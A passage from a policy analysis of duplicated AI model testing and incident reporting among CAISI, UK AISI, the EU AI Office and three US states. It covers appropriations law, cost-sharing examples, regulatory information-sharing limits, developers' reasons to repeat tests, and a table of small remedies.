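| Federal floor | Weaker state rules | Some repeated filing continues | In Trahan's November outline |

The strongest case for merger is replacing the three states' incident reports with one national filing, because their forms match. A single national tester is much harder to justify, because there would be no other test results to expose its mistakes. Congress could centralise reporting and still let several bodies test.

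### A one-page decision record

Whoever chooses a remedy should write down why, so that a successor can tell whether it worked. The record should name an owner and describe what would show that the remedy should be reversed. The example below is for the state incident reports and assumes that the three states haven't already agreed on a common form. Its targets are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
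|---|---|
| Finding | California, New York and Illinois ask developers for the same four facts about an incident, on separate forms |
| Evidence | The text of the three laws; a field-by-field comparison that found 100 percent repetition between California and New York; still needed: staff time per report, from two developers |
| Option | One shared form and one reference number per incident, with a copy to each state; each state keeps its own deadline and powers |
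| Options rejected | Telling each other, because developers would still file three times; a federal ceiling, because it needs a statute and could remove the 72-hour deadline |
| Owner | The head of New York's office in the Department of Financial Services, with written agreement from California and Illinois |
| Deadline | Form ready by 30 June 2027; review on 30 June 2028 |
| Measure of success | Developers use one form for at least 90 percent of incidents that all three states cover, and no report arrives late because of the shared system |
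| Sign to reverse it | A state misses an urgent report, confidential details leak through the system, or a change in one state's law makes the form longer for everyone |

The three offices could probably adopt the form under their existing powers. If it fails, each can go back to its own form without asking a legislature.

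## Separate budgets, mandates and incentives

The three state offices could adopt a shared incident form because it would cost little and none of them would give up any of its powers. Sharing a test is harder, even when two bodies agree that they are repeating each other's work. The law may restrict how they spend their money, one may be unable to show the other its evidence, or the developer may prefer to do the work again.

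### American rules on who pays

Congress funds federal agencies through appropriations, which an agency may spend only on their stated purposes and often only within one fiscal year. An agency that does another's work for free spends its money on something Congress didn't intend and leaves the other agency with more than Congress approved. Agencies generally can't transfer money to each other unless a statute allows it, according to GAO's *2023 Appropriations Law Forum* (2023).

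The Economy Act of 1932 is the main statute that does. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2008) quotes the House committee behind it, which hoped that agencies would use each other's staff and equipment instead of setting up "duplicating and overlapping activities" of their own. An agency may order work from another on four conditions:

- It has money available for that purpose.
- Its head decides that the order is in the government's best interest.
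- The other agency can do the work or hire a contractor to do it.
- Its head decides that a company couldn't do the work as conveniently or cheaply.

The agencies should also sign an agreement in advance, and the one that orders the work must pay what it actually costs.

#### A test of attacks on water plants

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asks CAISI to test whether a new model can attack the control systems of water plants. The test will take three months and cost $200,000 a month.

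DHS first checks that its appropriation covers assessing such threats, because it can't use CAISI to do anything it couldn't lawfully do itself. It then records why a company such as Irregular couldn't do the job as conveniently or cheaply. CAISI's access to unreleased models might be a good enough reason.

If the two agencies sign on 1 August, CAISI will have done $400,000 of work by 30 September. Assuming DHS is using one-year money, it must then release the remaining $200,000 and pay for October out of the next year's budget. A contract with a company avoids this problem because an agency can commit this year's money to work that the company will finish next year, provided the need is genuine this year. DHS could also keep its money committed if CAISI hired a contractor before 30 September. Congress wanted to stop agencies from using the Economy Act to make their budgets last longer, but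 this has made it easier for a private tester than a government one to work past the end of the fiscal year.

CAISI could hire temporary staff to fill the order. GAO considers it far more questionable for an agency to buy substantial equipment with money collected from possible customers solely to be able to take their orders. CAISI would therefore have trouble using this route to build a large computing cluster with other departments' money.

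CAISI also could not charge for a test that the law already required it to run, even if Congress had given it too little money. Similarly, the National Archives pays for the inspections of agencies' records that it starts itself, but it may charge an agency that requests a study if its own funds are insufficient. A law that required CAISI to run tests could therefore prevent other departments from paying for them, unless it also gave CAISI the money or permission to charge.

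DHS can buy the evidence from CAISI, but it can't hand over its final responsibility. In 1944, GAO let the Army refund retirement contributions for the Civil Service Commission because the Commission would audit the refunds and remain responsible for them. Similarly, CAISI could report that a model can disable a pump, but DHS would have to decide what to tell water companies.

#### When both agencies want the answer

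CAISI may want the same test for its own research. The two agencies can then share the cost in proportion to how much each benefits, as long as neither is already required to do the work. GAO approved such an arrangement in 1925 for three stations that measured the flow of the Colorado River, which the Geological Survey supervised while the Federal Power Commission paid its share.

Suppose $300,000 of the $600,000 test serves both agencies equally, $200,000 serves only DHS and $100,000 serves only CAISI. DHS should pay $350,000 and CAISI $250,000. If they split the bill in half, CAISI would pay for $50,000 of DHS's work.

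The rules become much stricter if the agencies set up a joint board to choose their tests every year. GAO's chapter on boards and committees in the same volume quotes the restriction for fiscal year 2006, which barred agencies from jointly funding a board, council or similar group unless a statute had already specifically approved the joint funding. The restriction comes from annual spending laws, so the two agencies would have to check the current wording.

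The Federal Executive Boards show how long such a problem can last. President Kennedy created them in 1961 to coordinate federal offices outside Washington, and the member agencies paid for them. The agencies lost their authority to fund the boards when Congress introduced the restriction in its spending laws for 1969. In 1973, GAO's field managers asked why they had to pay the boards' charges out of their own pockets. Congress exempted the boards in 1996.

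Agencies can work around the restriction. An agency with a substantial stake in a board's work can pay the whole cost, and the others can send people to the board's meetings but can't contribute staff or office space. The 2006 law also let agencies jointly fund specific projects and studies for the National Science and Technology Council, which counted STEM programmes. If the current law has the same exception, a joint AI evaluation might qualify as such a study.

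CAISI cannot use the Economy Act to share costs with UK AISI, because the Act covers only bodies of the US government. The two institutes would need some other legal authority to pay each other, or an arrangement that involves no payments.

### The budgets of CAISI and UK AISI

A September 2026 column in Mint puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at $10 million. It also reports that the British government gave UK AISI £240 million in 2025. That probably covers several years, since it would last about three and a half years at £66 million a year.

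These press figures show the rough scale of the difference but not its exact size, because the two governments have different fiscal years and may count computing and staff costs differently. The American figure seems to have changed little. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed $10 million for the US institute for 2024–25 and £100 million for the British one until 2030. Their figure for the EU AI Office, €46.5 million, was for setting it up, so it can't be compared with an annual budget.

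UK AISI's £66 million is about $86 million at an illustrative exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. The table shows two ways to split the cost of a $2 million joint evaluation.

| | CAISI pays | Share of its budget | UK AISI pays | Share of its budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $1 million | 10% | $1 million | 1.2% |
| Split by budget | $0.21 million | 2.1% | $1.79 million | 2.1% |

If the institutes split the cost of joint evaluations equally, CAISI could afford only a few a year. If they split it in proportion to their budgets, the British government would pay about 90 percent for results that both would use, and it might reasonably ask what else it was getting. CAISI could offer knowledge of American security concerns or help with access to a developer, but neither has an obvious price.

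The institutes can avoid the question by exchanging work. UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, might run the long hacking simulations while CAISI checks a sample and tests one narrower ability. Thurnherr and colleagues note that UK AISI has already run joint pre-release tests with the American, Japanese and Singaporean institutes.

### Why a regulator may need its own answer

Funding wouldn't determine which body has to make a decision. The EU AI Office, as a regulator, may have to justify a finding against a company in court, so it needs evidence it can disclose and defend. A confidential summary from UK AISI might help it decide where to look, but wouldn't be enough to support a fine.

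#### Two British regulators and one browser

Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser interested two British regulators for different reasons. These cookies let advertisers follow people from one website to another. The Information Commissioner's Office wanted less of this tracking. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) feared that advertisers would become more dependent on Google, and opened an investigation in January 2021.

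The UK's competition and privacy regulators both assessed Google's plan, since dropped, to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. They worked together but couldn't have replaced their two assessments with one, because a change that was good for privacy might still have harmed competition. In February 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted legally binding commitments from Google about how it would make the change, and the privacy regulator helped the CMA examine the plans.

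British law also limits what such regulators can tell each other. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA generally can't disclose information it obtained about a business through its official work, unless the business consents or the law otherwise permits it. Breaking this rule is a crime. The privacy regulator has a similar duty of confidence. A cooperation agreement between two regulators doesn't give them any new legal power to share information.

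UK AISI's limits come more from its arrangements with developers. According to Mint, its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements. If UK AISI found that a chatbot leaked users' data, the privacy regulator might have to repeat the test because UK AISI had promised to keep the result secret.

#### The EU AI Office and national authorities

The EU AI Act largely separates supervision of general-purpose AI models from supervision of the products built on them. The AI Office supervises the models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems sold or used in their countries.

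Suppose a Spanish company builds hiring software on Larkspur's model. The AI Office checks whether Larkspur meets its duties as the model's developer. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a Spanish authority checks whether the hiring software meets them. The software could fail that check because of the applicant data the company gave it, even if the AI Office found nothing wrong with the model.

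The Spanish authority may still need facts about the model that only Larkspur has. If it can't finish its investigation without them, Article 75 lets it send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days, and the authority must protect Larkspur's secrets. The authority can use the Office's evidence instead of testing the model again, but it still makes its own decision about the software.

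The AI Office has powers over both the model and the product when the same company makes them. Regulators would therefore divide the work differently for Larkspur's own hiring software than for the Spanish company's, even if the two products did the same job. An analyst should record who made the model and who made the product before deciding that two investigations overlap.

### Why legislatures create overlapping mandates

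Legislatures often divide a problem among agencies on purpose. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), an article by the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, argues that overlapping mandates are common in the United States and unlikely to disappear. Legislators may want several kinds of expertise, or a second agency in case the first neglects the job. They also bargain, since a committee that oversees one agency may support a bill only if that agency gets part of the new power. Other overlaps are accidental, because Congress passes laws decades apart without revising the earlier ones.

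Car regulation is a good example of overlapping mandates. The Transportation Department set fuel-economy standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible for air pollution. Burning less fuel also produces less carbon dioxide, so the two agencies' standards would largely overlap. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this overlap didn't excuse the EPA from its own duty. In 2010 the agencies, each acting under its own law, issued coordinated standards in one joint rule, which let carmakers design a single fleet to meet both.

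Freeman and Rossi describe several tools for coordinating agencies without changing their mandates. Agencies can consult each other before acting, sign agreements or make rules jointly, and the president can direct them to coordinate. All of these take staff time, so they aren't worth using for every small overlap. Their article is a legal argument supported by examples and doesn't measure how much repeated work each tool prevents.

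The car rule suggests that two agencies could agree on one set of AI evaluations and each write its own decision. But the EPA and the Transportation Department answered to the same president and Congress. CAISI, the EU AI Office and UK AISI answer to different authorities, so no one can order all three to cooperate.

An agency may also claim that an unplanned overlap was deliberate. Committee reports and debates from the time can show whether legislators knew about the older mandate. Even if they did, their reason for allowing the overlap may no longer apply. For example, if Congress wanted a second tester because the first had no experts, the second becomes harder to justify once the first has hired some.

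### Why developers repeat work

Developers can rely on each other's tests without a legislature's permission, and their mandates don't conflict, but they have other reasons to do the work themselves.

Liability is one reason developers may duplicate tests. If Larkspur relies on a rival's test and Larkspur's own model then injures someone, a court may ask why it thought a test of a different model was enough. Records of its own tests would be better evidence that it took reasonable care. Those records can also hurt the company, so it may ask its lawyers to commission sensitive tests in the hope that legal privilege will keep the results out of court. In the United States, a company that voluntarily gives privileged material to an outsider usually loses that protection. Larkspur could therefore have a reason to repeat a test privately when it would otherwise have shared one.

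Release schedules can also lead developers and outside testers to run similar tests. Suppose Larkspur saves a new checkpoint every week for eight weeks. By the time a two-week outside test finishes, the model it tested is two versions old. Larkspur's engineers need results within hours to decide what to change, so they run their own tests on every checkpoint. They couldn't have waited for an outside tester to run similar tasks on the last checkpoint, even though the two sets of tests may look like duplicates.

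Trade secrets give Larkspur a reason to limit what it shares. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Larkspur can share its secrets under a confidentiality agreement, but a detailed test record may reveal how a model reasons or which tools it can use, and a competitor could learn from either.

Reputation can encourage companies to do safety work but not necessarily to share it. Delaney and colleagues (2024) expected a good safety record to help a company attract staff and customers, and to reduce the damage if its model was involved in an accident. A company gets more credit for its own research than for using someone else's. It might also look worse than a rival that disclosed fewer flaws if it published every one it found.

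But commercial value doesn't always lead to secrecy. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful, yet it was the most common subject of the company papers Delaney and colleagues found. Companies may publish a general method for prestige while keeping the data and engineering that make it work well private.

Some developers also want several outside testers. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told the Mint columnist that evaluators should be diverse and that UK AISI would be a good candidate. Developers who think this way might share a reporting format but resist any plan to have only one tester.

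#### When sharing pays

Suppose Larkspur and a rival have each written a useful set of safety tests. A company that shares its set loses $3 million of its lead and saves the other company $5 million. Larkspur's gain or loss depends on what both do:

| | Rival shares | Rival doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur shares | Gains $2 million | Loses $3 million |
| Larkspur doesn't share | Gains $5 million | No change |

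Both companies would be better off if both shared their tests. But Larkspur is $3 million better off if it keeps its tests to itself, whatever the rival does, and the rival is in the same position, so neither shares.

Now suppose a large customer will buy only from developers that share their tests, and its business brings each of them $4 million in profit. Sharing now leaves Larkspur $1 million better off than not sharing, whatever the rival does. A fine of more than $3 million for keeping the tests secret would also make sharing the better choice. The figures are invented, but they show that an incentive must exceed what a company loses by sharing, even if the benefit to everyone else is much larger.

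Europe's chemicals law, REACH, has a rule of this kind. Companies that register the same substance may not repeat tests on vertebrate animals. A newcomer has to ask the earlier registrants for their data and pay a fair share of the cost, so the earlier companies recover some of their money and the newcomer can't gain an advantage by refusing to cooperate.

The US government has used its position as a customer to similar effect. Under its FedRAMP programme, a cloud company has its security assessed against common requirements, and many agencies can use the same file. A 2022 law requires agencies to presume that the assessment is adequate, although each agency still decides whether to use the service. Cloud companies have good reason to prepare a reusable file because it can help them sell to more than one agency.

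A rule modelled on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, would be harder to apply to AI models than to chemicals. A chemical is the same substance whichever company makes it, but AI models differ between developers and can change at any time. The rule could require developers to share test questions and methods. Sharing results would make sense only where several companies sell the same version of one model, as cloud providers often do.

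### The smallest change for each obstacle

Most of the obstacles have a fairly small remedy, though the body that wants to share often isn't the one that can provide it.

| Obstacle | Smallest change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| One-year money runs out during a test | Sign the agreement in October, at the start of the fiscal year | The two agencies |
| Agencies can't jointly fund a board | One sentence in a spending law that names the board | Congress |
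| CAISI can't charge for a test that is its legal duty | A clause that lets it accept payment from other agencies | Congress |
| One institute has far less money | A yearly exchange of work, with a list of what each will supply | The heads of the institutes |
| A body can't pass on a developer's information | A waiver that names the regulators allowed to see the results | The developer |
| Each regulator must reach its own decision | A shared file of evidence, with separate decisions | The regulators, unless a law prevents it |
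| A developer fears liability for relying on a shared test | A contract that says what the test covers and who pays if it is wrong | The developer and the tester |
| Sharing a test record would end its legal privilege | A law that preserves the privilege when a company gives the record to a safety institute | The legislature |
| Outside results arrive too late | Internal tests for early checkpoints and an outside test for the final one | The developer and the tester |
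| A test record contains trade secrets | A short description of the flaw and the fix, without the full record | The developer |
| A company that reports a flaw looks worse than its rivals | Publication of every company's results on the same day | The evaluator |

Three of the eleven changes need a new law. Congress has acted on GAO's proposals much less often than agencies have, so it makes sense to try the other eight first. The contract on liability is the weakest of the eight, because it can divide the cost of a claim between Larkspur and the tester but can't stop an injured person from suing either of them.

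The waiver is probably the easiest to try. A developer already signs an agreement when it gives UK AISI a model, and could add a paragraph that lets the institute share its results with, for example, CAISI and the EU AI Office. The developer might reasonably refuse to include a regulator that can fine it. In that case, the waiver could let UK AISI tell that regulator only which model it had tested, for which risk and when. The AI Office would still have to get the evidence from the developer, but it would know what to ask for.
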